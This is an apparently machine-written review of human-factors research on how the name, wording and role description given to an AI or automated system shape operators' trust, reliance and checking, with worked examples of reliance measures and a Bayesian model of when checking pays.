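# How describing an AI system's role affects operator scrutiny and trust

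## Role descriptions, trust and scrutiny: definitions and measures

People who work with an AI system rarely see how it arrives at its output. They see the output and some words about it, such as a product name, a line in the instructions, a job title, or a sentence that the system prints about itself. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have asked for decades why people rely on automation too much or too little. That work has led to the narrower question of whether the words alone make a difference when the output stays the same. An *operator* is anyone who uses, supervises, or signs off on a system's output. A *role description* is what an operator hears or reads about the system's function or standing.

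Suppose a delivery firm's software proposes a schedule for tomorrow's vans. The dispatcher always gets the same routes, but the heading above them may read "the schedule that minimises distance", "the system's recommendation" or "the system's decision".

The first heading gives a criterion, distance. A dispatcher might check whether distance is the right thing to minimize, given that customers have time windows and drivers have shifts, or might check nothing, since a minimum sounds impossible to improve on. "Recommendation" implies that somebody else decides, and the obvious check is to compare the plan with the one the dispatcher would have drawn up alone. "Decision" sounds settled, so the dispatcher needs reasons to overturn the plan rather than reasons to accept it, and may also wonder who is responsible if a van is late.

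All of this is conjecture from the words, and only evidence can show whether operators behave this way. But the checks a person can use do depend on what kind of source they think they are dealing with. Yu, Talwalkar and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 people from journalism, law, medicine and the public sector for *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* One legal interviewee complained about software scores for the risk of reoffending, which had replaced testimony from probation officers. A lawyer can cross-examine an expert witness but has no comparable procedure for a score. A public-sector interviewee, by contrast, called AI recommendations "just another piece of information" for the people deciding.

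In the courtroom case, the system's label changed along with its place in the procedure, so their effects are hard to separate. If "decision" means that the vans will leave on this schedule unless someone intervenes, the dispatcher has learned a fact about the system and should act on it. To isolate the effect of a description, an experimenter has to hold constant both the system's function and its output.

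A *decision support system* gives information or advice to a person who formally makes the decision. An *objective function* is the quantity that designers build a system to maximize or minimize, which in the example is the total distance. An *anthropomorphic description* gives a system human traits such as thinking, wanting or deciding, so the third heading is a mild case.

### Trust, reliance and scrutiny

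*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines *trust* as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability, a definition that much later work adopted. Earlier writers had used the word for an expectation, a willingness to take a risk, or the state of being at risk. Researchers usually measure trust by questionnaire. *Reliance* is the operator's act of accepting the system's output, following it, or delegating to the system.

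Lee and See placed trust and reliance in a sequence taken from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein. Beliefs about a thing shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour as far as circumstances permit, which they often do not. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to engage it, or may judge that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (2025) that people also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload, whatever they think of it.

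*Scrutiny* is the checking an operator does, and researchers measure it by time spent, information opened or errors caught. It is separate from reliance, so both can be high, as when a dispatcher examines every route and then accepts them all, or both low, as when a dispatcher rejects a schedule after a glance.

Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed the studies that correlate trust in automation with dependence on it. They found that the correlation across people was on average quite low, so people who trust automation more do not necessarily depend on it more. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* reports a correlation that is generally positive but varies widely in strength. Some experiments find that trust and reliance match closely, while others find a clear gap between them. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on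 a simple averaging strategy* summarises the work of one group that coined the phrase "trust reliance paradox" for this gap after watching people answer comprehension questions with a chatbot's help. The students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), an interview and think-aloud study, showed the same paradox. They trusted human experts but made little use of them because of social barriers, and they relied heavily on AI systems that they said they trusted less.

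In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025), by contrast, trust predicted behaviour rather well. Medical doctors worked through 30 diagnoses with a simulated assistant. For each one, they answered, saw the assistant's answer, answered again, learned the truth and then rated their trust from 0 to 10. When a doctor's first answer differed from the assistant's, the doctor switched to a wrong diagnosis 26% of the time if trust was high and 8% of the time if it was lower. Doctors rejected 68% of correct diagnoses when trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

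These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies ask different questions. Patton and Wickens ask whether people who trust more also rely more. Srinivasan and Thomason ask whether a doctor's latest trust rating is associated with what that doctor does on the next case, and they cite earlier work in which a general propensity to trust failed to predict reliance. Their study did not assign the doctors' trust levels, so the link is a correlation. A new role label that raises trust scores by a point may or may not change what people accept, so acceptance has to be measured directly.

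### Calibrated trust and its three bases

Operators can trust a system more or less than its capability warrants, and Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* trusted their navigation system too much. They failed to step in when it malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Paper mill operators trusted automated controllers too little, and by rejecting them lost much of the benefit.

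*Calibrated trust* matches how reliable the system is in the case at hand. Lee and See divide it into calibration proper, resolution and specificity. Calibration proper is the match between trust and the system's capability. Resolution is how precisely trust varies with capability. A dispatcher who trusts software that is right 60% of the time about as much as software that is right 95% of the time has poor resolution. Specificity can be functional, such as trusting the software's city routes but doubting its rural ones, or temporal, such as trusting it less on the morning of a snowstorm. Without specificity, an operator can have the right level of trust on average and still misjudge most individual cases.

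Lee and See name three bases of trust in automation. *Performance* is what the automation does, including its record, reliability and competence at the operator's task. *Process* is how it works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. *Purpose* is why its designers made it and whether the present use falls within what they intended. The heading "minimises distance" gives a dispatcher some information about process and purpose, but none about performance, such as how often the routes work.

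A description can still affect trust, because people reason from one basis to another. They infer something about the mechanism from the designers' intent, then use that to estimate how well the system will perform. This is the most plausible way that wording alone could raise or lower trust before the operator has seen any output. According to Lee and See, trust suffers when what people inferred does not fit what they observe, and trust that rests on one basis is volatile. This suggests that the effect should weaken once an operator has months of routes to look back on, because those are a better source than the heading.

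In their account, people trust an engineer they have never met because education and regulation govern anyone who holds that role, and the title stands for those institutions. Calling a program an "analyst" or an "engineer" implies similar backing, but there may be no such institutions behind it.

Lee later thought the emphasis on calibration was too narrow. Chiou and Lee (2023) argue in *Trusting Automation* that the effort to calibrate trust to a system's capability has neglected the relational side of working with increasingly capable automation. This objection has some force for systems that firms present as colleagues, because people expect more of a colleague than a known error rate. But for a dispatcher who must accept or reject a schedule, the error rate in the case at hand is still most of what matters.

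### Why "optimises" can be read two ways

The verb in the dispatcher's first heading is ambiguous, and a distinction drawn by the philosopher Daniel Dennett helps explain how. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), Dennett imagines someone playing against a chess computer and trying to predict its next move. The player could take the *design stance* and use knowledge of the program to follow its instructions through to the result. The player could in principle take the *physical stance* and trace the machine's electrical state. Or the player could take the *intentional stance*, ascribing information and goals to the computer and working out the most rational move given both. Dennett thought the intentional stance was the only practical choice against the best chess programs of 1971, which had become too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance.

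He did not claim that the computer really has beliefs. People choose a stance for practical reasons, and the same person may switch between them, taking the intentional stance when playing against the machine, the design stance when rewriting its program, and the physical stance when repairing it.

"Optimises" fits both of the stances that matter to a dispatcher, the design stance and the intentional stance, because of what Dennett means by rationality. In the chess case he means only "optimal design relative to a goal", or to a weighted set of goals, within constraints. The scheduling software returns the schedule with the smallest total distance among those that satisfy the constraints. A dispatcher can read that as a description of a calculation, which is the design stance, or of a planner that wants short routes and knows how to get them, which is the intentional stance.

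Both readings lead the operator to predict the same schedule as long as nothing goes wrong, but they leave the operator exposed to different errors. A prediction based on the system's design fails if some part malfunctions. A prediction based on its goals also fails if the design is poor, because it assumes that the design is optimal. So a dispatcher who thinks of the system as a calculation has reason to ask what went into D and S, and whether anyone entered the warehouse's new closing time, while one who thinks of it as a planner may assume it already knew the new time.

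Dennett remarks that when a person does something unexpected, observers first revise their view of what the person knew or wanted, and only later question the person's rationality. If operators treated the system routing the vans the same way, they would take an absurd detour as evidence that it knew about roadworks. Dennett was not writing about operators, so this extension is an inference, but it suggests how the wording of a role description could lower scrutiny.

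*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a test, the unity condition, for when it is better to explain behaviour by beliefs and desires. The explanation should pick out a pattern that no single lower-level explanation covers. "The animal wants food" passes this test because the animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many different signals, and no single chemical explanation covers just that range of behaviour. One can also say that a thermostat closed its switch because it wanted the room at 65 degrees and thought that closing the switch would achieve this, but one simple mechanism explains everything the thermostat does. A route optimiser is close to the thermostat, since one calculation covers all its behaviour. The case for talk of goals is stronger for a general conversational model that plans routes among many other tasks.

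### Measuring reliance

Suppose the software produces 100 schedules, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. The dispatcher accepts 76 of the right ones and 12 of the wrong ones, so agreement is 88%. *Under-reliance*, the rejection of correct output, is 4 out of 80, or 5%. *Over-reliance*, the acceptance of wrong output, is 12 out of 20, or 60%.

An agreement rate of 88% for a system that is right 80% of the time looks respectable, and it conceals a dispatcher who misses most of the bad schedules. It would conceal very different dispatchers equally well:

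| Dispatcher | Right schedules accepted (of 80) | Wrong schedules accepted (of 20) | Agreement | Under-reliance | Over-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 76 | 12 | 88% | 5% | 60% |
| B | 80 | 8 | 88% | 0% | 40% |
| C | 68 | 20 | 88% | 15% | 100% |

Dispatcher C rejects only good schedules but has the same agreement rate as B. If a study reports only agreement, a description that turned B into C would appear to have had no effect.

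Dispatcher A may have accepted some of those 12 wrong schedules out of deference, and others because A would have made the same mistake unaided. To tell these cases apart, researchers ask people for their own answer before showing them the system's. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines *switch fraction* as the number of times people changed their answer to match the system's, divided by the number of times they first disagreed with it.

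Suppose each schedule poses a yes-or-no question, and A at first disagreed with 18 of the right outputs and 15 of the wrong ones. A then switched to the system's answer on 14 of the 18 and 7 of the 15, so the switch fraction is 21 out of 33, or about 64%. *Knowing About Knowing* also uses two finer rates. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases where A switched to the system's answer, out of those where A was initially wrong and the system was right. Here it is 14 out of 18, or 78%. Relative self-reliance is the share of cases where A kept the original answer, out of those where A was initially right and the system was wrong. Here it is 8 out of 15, or 53%.

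If only the disagreements are counted, over-reliance is 7 out of 15, or 47%, and under-reliance is 4 out of 18, or 22%. The same behaviour gave 60% and 5% when all the outputs were counted. Both pairs of figures are correct, but a reader comparing over-reliance across papers needs to know which denominator each one used. Srinivasan and Thomason count only disagreements. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments. Ten judged reliance by the final answer alone, ten took the first answer into account, and two used a third scheme based on the technology's influence on the decision.

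*Automation bias*, which is closely related to over-reliance, is the tendency to follow automated output instead of searching for evidence oneself. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes a definition from Mosier and colleagues that distinguishes two kinds of error. In an omission error, the dispatcher overlooks a closed bridge because the software raised no alert. In a commission error, the dispatcher sends the van along a wrong route because the software proposed it. Counts of accepted outputs capture commission errors well but can miss omission errors altogether, since there may have been no output to accept.

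### Measuring the weight of advice

Many outputs are numbers, and a person can move part of the way towards a number. *Weight of advice* is the share of the distance from first estimate to advice that the person covers:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

A dispatcher first estimates that a route will take 100 minutes. The system estimates 140, and the dispatcher settles on 110. The weight given to the advice is (110 − 100) / (140 − 100) = 10/40 = 0.25. A weight of 0 means the advice changed nothing, and 1 means the dispatcher adopted it fully. People tend to stay near their own first answer even when the adviser is human. Yaniv (2004) found this in *Receiving Other People's Advice* by inferring how respondents weighted their own opinions and the adviser's. Himmelstein and Budescu (2022) give 0.2 to 0.3 as a common average weight.

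That average can mislead because different responses can produce the same value. Himmelstein and Budescu model advice-taking as a choice among declining the advice, adopting it and compromising. A mean weight of 0.25 could come from four dispatchers who each move a quarter of the way toward the advice, or from three who ignore it and one who copies it and may have stopped checking. The formula is also undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because the denominator is then zero. Researchers commonly record a move away from the advice as a weight of zero, which hides active rejection.

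Researchers can use this measure to test the effect of a label. They give two groups identical advice, tell one that it comes from an algorithm and the other that it comes from a person, and compare how much weight each group gives it. Experiments have found both *algorithm aversion*, which is giving advice less weight because it comes from an algorithm, and *algorithm appreciation*, which is giving it more weight for that reason.

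### Measuring scrutiny and trust

Researchers can measure scrutiny by time spent, clicks and pages viewed, but these measures can disagree. *Check the box!* reports an experiment on AI-based personnel selection that recorded all three. In the first task, participants whom the researchers had alerted to possible system errors spent an average of 121 seconds on one level of the system's pages, compared with 234 seconds for the control group. But the alerted group clicked more on that level (33 times against 28) and spent longer on the detail pages (74 seconds against 48). Each group had about 30 people and individuals varied enormously, so these averages are only suggestive, but they show how researchers measuring time and researchers counting clicks could reach opposite conclusions about the same participants.

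In the literature on complacency, which *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* summarises, infrequent monitoring counts as complacency only if it falls below some norm and failures follow. A dispatcher who only glances at a system that is almost never wrong may be using their time sensibly. Caught errors are therefore the most informative measure of scrutiny, provided that the researcher has planted errors to catch.

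Trust is harder to observe. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) sorts existing measures into self-report, behavioural and physiological. Questionnaires are quick, but *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* notes that many mix items about attitude with items about intention. The same paper warns against inferring trust from behaviour, because two people can both choose to rely on a system when only one of them thinks it is trustworthy. An acceptance rate therefore measures reliance, even if a study calls it "trust".

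### What vignettes, task experiments and field data can show

In a *vignette study*, participants read a short account of a system and answer questions about it. The researcher can change a single word of the account, so this method is the best at isolating the effect of a description. It can also cover matters that are hard to stage, such as who deserves blame for an accident. But participants have no schedule to check and lose nothing by being wrong. Their answers are evidence about their expectations and stated trust. Because trust is only weakly linked to reliance, there is little reason to assume they would check what they say they would.

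*Task experiments* show people outputs and record what they do. Researchers know which outputs are wrong, so they can count cases of over-reliance and under-reliance, and randomly assigning the label lets them attribute a difference to it. The drawback is limited realism. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay people or crowd workers, and seven simulated the AI. Twenty asked for a first answer before showing the advice, which the finer measures require but few workplaces do. A dispatcher who opens the software's schedule before committing to a plan has nothing to compare it with. A label could plausibly matter more in that situation, and most of these experiments would not detect the difference.

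These experiments also give participants the tool. Yu and colleagues observe that reliance on a tool presupposes adoption, which means using it voluntarily and consistently, and that people at work may never open it. If a description discourages operators from using a system at all, an experiment that provides the system will miss that effect.

*Field data* come from real work, through logs, interviews and accident records. They show experienced people with something at stake, over months, but seldom show what the right answer was, so a log may yield an agreement rate and nothing finer. Ibrahim and colleagues searched 1,339 reports in the AI Incident Database for cases in which people had relied on a system without adequate checking, and traced how the number and share of such reports changed from 2015 to 2025. The reports establish that such failures happen, but they cannot give a rate per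 use, because nobody files a report when a dispatcher catches the mistake. Firms also seldom change a description by itself. When a vendor renames its "route optimiser" an "AI dispatcher", the new name usually arrives with a new version of the software, so the log records the combined effect of both.

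## What people expect from the name and wording alone

Experimenters can change a system's name while leaving everything else the same, which vendors seldom do. Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022) did this in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* because they suspected that the choice of name affected the results of studies on how people react to automated decisions. Researchers in this field usually describe the system to participants in a sentence or two, calling it an "algorithm", a "computer program" or "artificial intelligence", and few explain their choice. Langer and colleagues reasoned that people who know nothing about how a system works or how well it performs must form an impression from whatever stands out in the description.

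Operators on their first day with new software, drivers who know an assistance system mainly by its brand name, and office workers whose manager introduces a program as a new employee are all in much the same position.

### What ten terms suggest

In the first of two online experiments, 397 adults, most of them in the United Kingdom, each saw one of ten terms without being told what the system did or who used it. They rated their agreement, from 1 to 5, with statements such as "the term is controllable by humans", with their assigned term in place of "the term".

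The statements covered six properties. Machine competence meant great capabilities and many possible uses, and complexity meant being hard to understand. Controllability was whether humans can control the thing, and anthropomorphism was whether it has intentions, beliefs, desires or a mind of its own. The remaining two were familiarity and tangibility, which is whether the term brings a clear shape to mind. The average ratings for five of the six were:

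| Term | Competence | Complexity | Controllability | Anthropomorphism | Familiarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | 4.23 | 3.25 | 4.22 | 1.65 | 4.34 |
| Computer program | 4.10 | 3.51 | 3.91 | 1.76 | 3.80 |
| Artificial intelligence | 4.01 | 3.76 | 3.52 | 2.39 | 2.98 |
| Technical system | 3.88 | 3.60 | 3.78 | 1.74 | 3.54 |
| Robot | 3.85 | 3.82 | 3.93 | 1.90 | 2.54 |
| Algorithm | 3.74 | 3.66 | 3.69 | 1.97 | 3.26 |
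| Automated system | 3.71 | 3.19 | 3.64 | 1.82 | 3.46 |
| Machine learning | 3.69 | 3.79 | 3.38 | 2.09 | 2.79 |
| Decision support system | 3.45 | 3.24 | 3.37 | 2.33 | 2.55 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 3.44 | 3.68 | 3.43 | 1.93 | 2.29 |

People rated "artificial intelligence" as more competent than an "algorithm" or an "automated system", and as more complex than an "automated system". But they rated a "computer" as much easier to control and at least as competent, so high expectations evidently don't require an impressive name. "Artificial intelligence" also scored highest for human-like traits, though its average of 2.39 still leaned towards disagreement. Most of these participants did not think that AI has beliefs or desires, but they rejected the idea less firmly than they did for a computer.

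The result for "decision support system" matters most for operators. Participants thought such a system no more controllable than "artificial intelligence" and almost as human-like, even though it leaves the decision to a person. They did rate it low on competence, 0.56 points below AI, which is more than one standard deviation of the answers in either group. Few knew the term, and some may have noticed only the word "decision". Professionals trained on such systems would probably read it differently, but a vendor who uses the term to tell newcomers that they are in charge may not succeed.

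The choice of term accounted for 44% of the variation in familiarity and 36% in tangibility, but only 18% in competence, 14% each in controllability and anthropomorphism, and 11% in complexity. Most of the disagreement about a system's competence or controllability was therefore among people who had read the same term.

The same participants then compared their system with a human on 13 tasks, using a scale from 1 (worse than a human) to 5 (better). The choice of term made no significant difference. The largest estimated gap between "artificial intelligence" and any of the other nine terms was 0.14 points, whereas the gap between the task people thought most suitable for a machine, predicting the weather, and the least suitable, diagnosing mental illness, was about 1.8. Langer and colleagues suggest that an explicit comparison with a person may lead people to treat every term as meaning "not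 a human". If they are right, a name may matter more to a buyer judging whether a system is capable than to a dispatcher with a rival plan, who is more likely to judge whether it is better than a dispatcher.

### The term compared with the task

The second experiment, with 622 participants, tested the terms in workplace stories. Langer and colleagues took the stories from an earlier study by Min Kyung Lee and changed the term for the decision-maker. In one story, the decision-maker uses data on past breakdowns to assign a factory worker called Chris to check a machine component. In the other, it evaluates Chris's performance at a call centre from the content and tone of his calls. Every participant read that the decision-maker acted "autonomously without human intervention", so the system's formal role stayed constant. Each person read one story with one term and rated their trust in the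 quality of the decision from 1 to 7.

| Decision-maker | Trust: evaluates calls | Trust: assigns maintenance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | 4.61 | 5.38 | 0.77 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 3.67 | 4.60 | 0.93 |
| Algorithm | 3.06 | 4.73 | 1.67 |
| Robot | 3.04 | 5.14 | 2.10 |
| Automated system | 2.77 | 4.86 | 2.09 |
| Computer program | 2.66 | 5.28 | 2.62 |
| Artificial intelligence | 2.48 | 4.94 | 2.46 |

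A system's name can noticeably shift stated trust, but its intended task shifts it more. Reading down a column shows the effect of the name. The highest- and lowest-rated machine terms differ by 1.19 points for call evaluation and 0.68 for maintenance. Reading across a row shows the effect of the task, which averages about two points for the machine terms. Fairness ratings followed the same pattern, differing by at most about one point between terms and by 1.5 to 2.8 points between tasks.

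The ranking of names also changes with the task. The term "statistical model" came first for evaluating calls and last for assigning maintenance, and this reversal was statistically significant. Tech Monitor's report that participants saw the "statistical model" as the most trustworthy and the fairest is true of the average over both stories. One possible reason for the reversal is that "sophisticated statistical model" sounds more careful than "AI" when a person is being judged, but needlessly elaborate when somebody has to look at a machine part, though Langer and colleagues did not test this. Nobody in the experiment had seen the system fail, and a name's effect on trust may change after a failure.

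Lee's original study found that people trusted an algorithm to assign work about as much as they trusted a manager. Langer and colleagues reproduced this result with "computer program" and "robot", for which trust was not significantly lower than for the manager, but not with the other four terms. They conclude that the choice of term can determine whether a finding replicates, but their data only partly support this. They failed to reproduce Lee's result even with "algorithm", the term she used, so something besides terminology must have differed between the two studies. The terms also made no significant difference to a seven-question measure of procedural justice, which covered matters such as whether Chris could appeal. The study measured fairness and trust with only one question each, and single-question measures are noisier.

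### Human-like wording and longer descriptions

Critics of AI marketing object particularly to verbs such as "knows", "decides" and "tells". They argue that these verbs make a product sound more capable than it is, so people will rely on it too much. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) tested whether human-like wording affects trust. They invented 16 products in eight pairs, such as two legal recommendation tools or two drone products, and wrote two pitches of under 80 words for each product, one in human-like terms and one in plain terms.

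The human-like pitches used four kinds of language: verbs of thinking (the product "believes"), verbs of independent action ("chooses"), biological metaphors ("neurons"), and verbs of communication ("tells"). For each pair, participants saw one product described in human-like wording and the other in plain wording, assigned at random. They then chose which product they would trust more for their own use, or which they thought would give its users better output.

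The 954 participants chose the product with the human-like pitch 51% of the time when asked about personal trust (2,544 of 4,985 choices), and 51% of the time when asked about better output. Neither figure differs significantly from an even split. With almost 5,000 choices, the study would very likely have detected a preference as small as 53%, so this is fairly good evidence that human-like wording has no general effect on which product people say they trust.

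Results varied by product. In the first of the two studies, 64% of the people who chose IntelliTrade, a financial recommender, had seen its human-like version. The figure was 41% for AI Scan Guards, a drone product, so the plain version did better. Of two legal tools with the same kind of wording, one did better in its plain version (40%) and the other in its human-like version (53%).

Inie and colleagues swapped the kinds of language between products in a second study. Descriptions of the recommenders and personal assistants used verbs of thinking in the first study and verbs of action in the second, and people leaned towards the human-like versions in both. The kind of product seems to matter more here than the particular verbs. However, the advantage of plain wording for the drones disappeared after the swap.

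These product-level results need some caution. Across the two studies, five of the 32 tests on individual pairs were significant, when chance alone would produce one or two. Only the first study found an overall association between product and preferred wording for personal trust. The participants' comments offer a better explanation for why wording had so little influence. People wrote that they had picked the product that could do less harm if it failed, that they would let AI carry goods sooner than passengers, or that computers are better with numbers than with text. Some favoured a product because they assumed a human expert was supervising it, even when the pitch didn't mention one. People could learn what a product was for from its 80-word pitch, and they used that information, whereas the participants in Langer's first experiment had only the name.

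Participants had to choose one of the two products even if they distrusted both, so the result shows only which they trusted more. It cannot show whether human-like language in advertising raises trust in AI products generally.

Longer texts about AI had no greater effect. *The Influence of Framing, Domain and Task Type on Trust in AI* (Guidi, Reina and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment, with hypotheses published in advance, on 280 Italian participants. One group read a "human-centred" narrative about the history and development of AI, another read a technical account of what AI can do in language and reasoning tasks, and a control group read a recipe for tiramisu. Everyone then rated six imagined AI systems in healthcare, insurance and personal relationships on seven-point scales.

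Neither narrative changed trust significantly compared with the recipe. Willingness to follow the system came closest to showing an effect, averaging 4.51 after the technical text, 4.30 after the recipe and 4.25 after the history. But the domain had a large effect on every rating. People were most favourable to AI in insurance, less so in medicine, and least in relationships. Guidi and colleagues had also expected the human-centred text to help in medicine and relationships and the technical one to help in insurance. They found no such pattern, but concede that their sample may have been too small to detect it.

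A whole page of text had less effect than a single noun in Langer's call-centre story. This may be because the narratives were about AI in general and didn't cover the status of the particular system participants would deal with. All three groups then read the same scenarios, from which they learned that they would be dealing with an AI and what it was for. The technical text was also hard to follow, scoring an average of 3.22 out of 5 for comprehensibility, compared with 4.18 for the history. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that background reading changes trust much, but weaker reason to doubt that a label on the screen has an effect.

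### Expectations during use

Everyone in the experiments so far rated a system they had never used. Using a system might correct a false expectation, or the expectation might influence the interaction. In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues (2023) had participants talk to the same mental health support chatbot after telling each of them that it was caring, that it was manipulative, or that it had no motives. Zewe, in *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, reports that most of the people who were told it was caring believed so. Those who perceived a caring motive also found the chatbot more trustworthy, empathetic and effective.

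The comparison between people who did and did not perceive a caring motive is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers controlled what participants were told but not what they perceived. Participants formed that perception after a conversation, and someone whose conversation went well could easily conclude both that the chatbot cares and that it works. There is stronger evidence that what participants were told affected how they saw the chatbot and how they wrote to it, as Zewe also reports.

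That change in behaviour makes the effect of a description harder to study, because a chatbot responds to what the user writes. Pat Pataranutaporn told MIT News that "when the person changes their behavior, that changes the AI, as well". Scheduling software, by contrast, returns the same routes whatever the dispatcher thinks of it. A person who believes a chatbot is caring may confide in it, get warmer replies, and then accurately rate it as warm. Part of the description's effect would then come from a real difference in output, not from a different judgement of the same output. An experimenter could isolate the difference in judgement by showing identical transcripts to groups given different descriptions.

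Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do the same*, used a sham AI to test the effect of expectation alone, much as medical researchers use a placebo. In each trial, a letter flashed up for about 50 milliseconds, and the participant pressed a key to say which of two similar letters, such as E and F, it had been. Each person did 400 trials with electrodes on their fingers. They believed that an AI was adapting the task to their performance and stress for half of the trials, and that it was switched off and the pace was random for the other half. In fact, there was no AI, and the pace was random throughout.

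The researchers also varied the description. Of the 64 people in the final analysis, 31 read that the system was "reliable" and "safe" and had improved performance and reduced stress in earlier users. The other 33 read that it was "unreliable" and "risky" and had worsened performance and increased stress.

Both groups expected to do better with the AI on. People who had just read that the system worsened its users' performance still thought it would help them, and they still believed this after the task. In a separate online study with 95 people, a negative description again did not lower expectations. Participants also performed somewhat better on average when they believed the AI was active, though Kloft and colleagues call this difference only descriptive.

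To see where the advantage came from, Kloft and colleagues fitted a drift-diffusion model, which treats a quick choice as a gradual build-up of evidence until it reaches a threshold. The model's quantities include the speed at which evidence accumulates, the distance to the threshold, and the time needed to perceive the letter and press the key. The threshold is the closest thing in this task to scrutiny, because a person with a low threshold answers on little evidence. They found no effect of the description, although they had thought it plausible that a positive one would lower the threshold and a negative one raise it. When people believed an AI was active, they accumulated evidence faster and their response style changed somewhat, whichever description they had read.

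So the statement that an AI was switched on seemed to matter, while the adjectives around it did not. This fits the high competence ratings for "artificial intelligence" in Langer's first experiment. It is also compatible with the low trust in AI at the call centre, since a person can expect a machine to perform well and still not want it to judge an employee.

Negative descriptions may still have an effect. Groups of about 30 can miss a moderate effect, and Kloft and colleagues cite an experiment by Halbhuber and colleagues in which negative expectations about delay made people play video games worse. They also cite work by Villa and colleagues, who found that high expectations of a sham AI led people to take more risks. For operators, that is more worrying than slightly better letter recognition. The sham AI in the letter task never proposed an answer for participants to accept or reject,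 so the results are evidence about performance, not reliance.

### From ratings to following advice

Langer and colleagues suggested, in a passage that Tech Monitor quoted, that people who trust a "statistical model" more may be more likely to use and rely on it. This was a prediction, since their participants only filled in ratings. Chacon, Montecino and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of terminology on use and preference in algorithmic systems*, came closer to testing this prediction, using the words "algorithm" and "chatbot".

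In the first of two preregistered studies, 115 people said whether they would prefer advice from a human or from a system under one of several names, both for predicting stock prices and for measuring romantic attraction. The second study randomly assigned 568 people to a term and a task, and measured both their preference and the weight they gave to the advice. People preferred an "algorithm" to a "chatbot", and they also followed advice more when it was labeled "algorithm". This held for romantic attraction as well as for stock prices, so the preference does not seem to depend on the task being objective.

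In this experiment, a difference in stated preference did come with a difference in behaviour. It is the clearest evidence so far that a noun can change what people do with advice. It is less clear whether people were wrong to respond to the noun. "Chatbot" suggests a program built for conversation and "algorithm" one built for calculation, so someone forecasting a share price with no other information could sensibly prefer the algorithm. The label is then a clue to what the system is, and it misleads only if both names refer to the same system.

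*Taking Advice from ChatGPT* (Zhang, 2023) found no such effect, although the contrast it tested looks larger. In this preregistered study, 118 students answered 2,828 multiple-choice questions in 25 academic subjects, received advice from a GPT model, and could then change their answers. A label attributed the advice to either an "AI chatbot" or a human "expert". The label did not significantly affect how much weight the students gave the advice.

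The two findings are compatible because Zhang compared a machine with a person, while Chacon and colleagues compared names for machines. People can prefer an algorithm to a chatbot and still treat a chatbot much like an expert. The tasks also differ. Nobody has firm grounds for predicting romantic attraction, but a student facing an exam question knows something about the subject and might be expected to judge the advice on its content and ignore the label.

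Zhang's other results make that last explanation doubtful, because the students did not give significantly more weight to correct than to incorrect advice. Adding a written justification made no significant difference either. If operators cannot tell good output from bad, a name that makes them follow the system more will both reduce under-reliance and increase over-reliance.

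## How claims about competence change the effort spent on checking

An operator who cannot judge an output at a glance can often check it by working through the case. A dispatcher can trace a route on the map, and a recruiter can read the whole résumé as well as the software's score. Whether checking seems worth the time depends on how likely the operator thinks the system is to be wrong. A new operator's first estimate usually comes from the system's supplier, in a phrase such as "highly accurate" or "correct in 95% of cases".

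### A model of when to check

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua builds a simple model of this choice. A recruiter must decide whether to interview a candidate who is either good or bad, and initially believes the candidate is good with probability p. A machine with precision a then gives the candidate a score s between 0 and 1. The score has probability density a·s^(a−1) if the candidate is good and a·(1−s)^(a−1) if the candidate is bad. When a is 1, both densities are flat and the recruiter learns nothing from the score. As a grows, good candidates' scores cluster near 1 and bad candidates' scores near 0.

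Bayes' rule combines the recruiter's starting estimate with the score:

P(good, given s) = s^(a−1)·p / [s^(a−1)·p + (1−s)^(a−1)·(1−p)]

The recruiter can act on this probability alone, or spend effort C to examine the candidate and find out for certain. A correct decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, so checking yields 1 − C. Without checking, the recruiter picks the likelier answer and is right with probability P or 1 − P, whichever is larger. So checking is worthwhile only if P lies between C and 1 − C. Dell’Acqua assumes that C is below one half, because otherwise a coin toss would beat checking.

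Suppose that half of all candidates are good, the effort of checking is set at 0.2, and the machine gives a candidate a score of 0.7. A recruiter who believes that the precision is 2 calculates the probability that the candidate is good as 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3) = 0.70. This is between 0.2 and 0.8, so the recruiter checks. A recruiter who believes that the precision is 4 calculates 0.343 / (0.343 + 0.027) = 0.93 and interviews the candidate without checking. If the true precision is 2, that unchecked decision is wrong 30% of the time, though the recruiter thinks the risk is 7%.

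Treating *a*, the machine's precision, as a belief that a description can inflate extends Dell'Acqua's model. Dell'Acqua considers only algorithm aversion, where people think the machine is less precise than it is. The same formula also works for overestimates, and can be used to calculate how many wrong decisions a false claim could cause over many candidates. Suppose the true precision is 2, half the candidates are good, and all scores from 0 to 1 are equally common. A recruiter who knows the true precision checks every score between 0.2 and 0.8, which is 60% of cases, and makes the wrong decision in 4% of all cases. A recruiter who uses the same machine but believes its precision is 4 checks only scores between about 0.39 and 0.61, which is 23% of cases, and makes the wrong decision in 15% of all cases.

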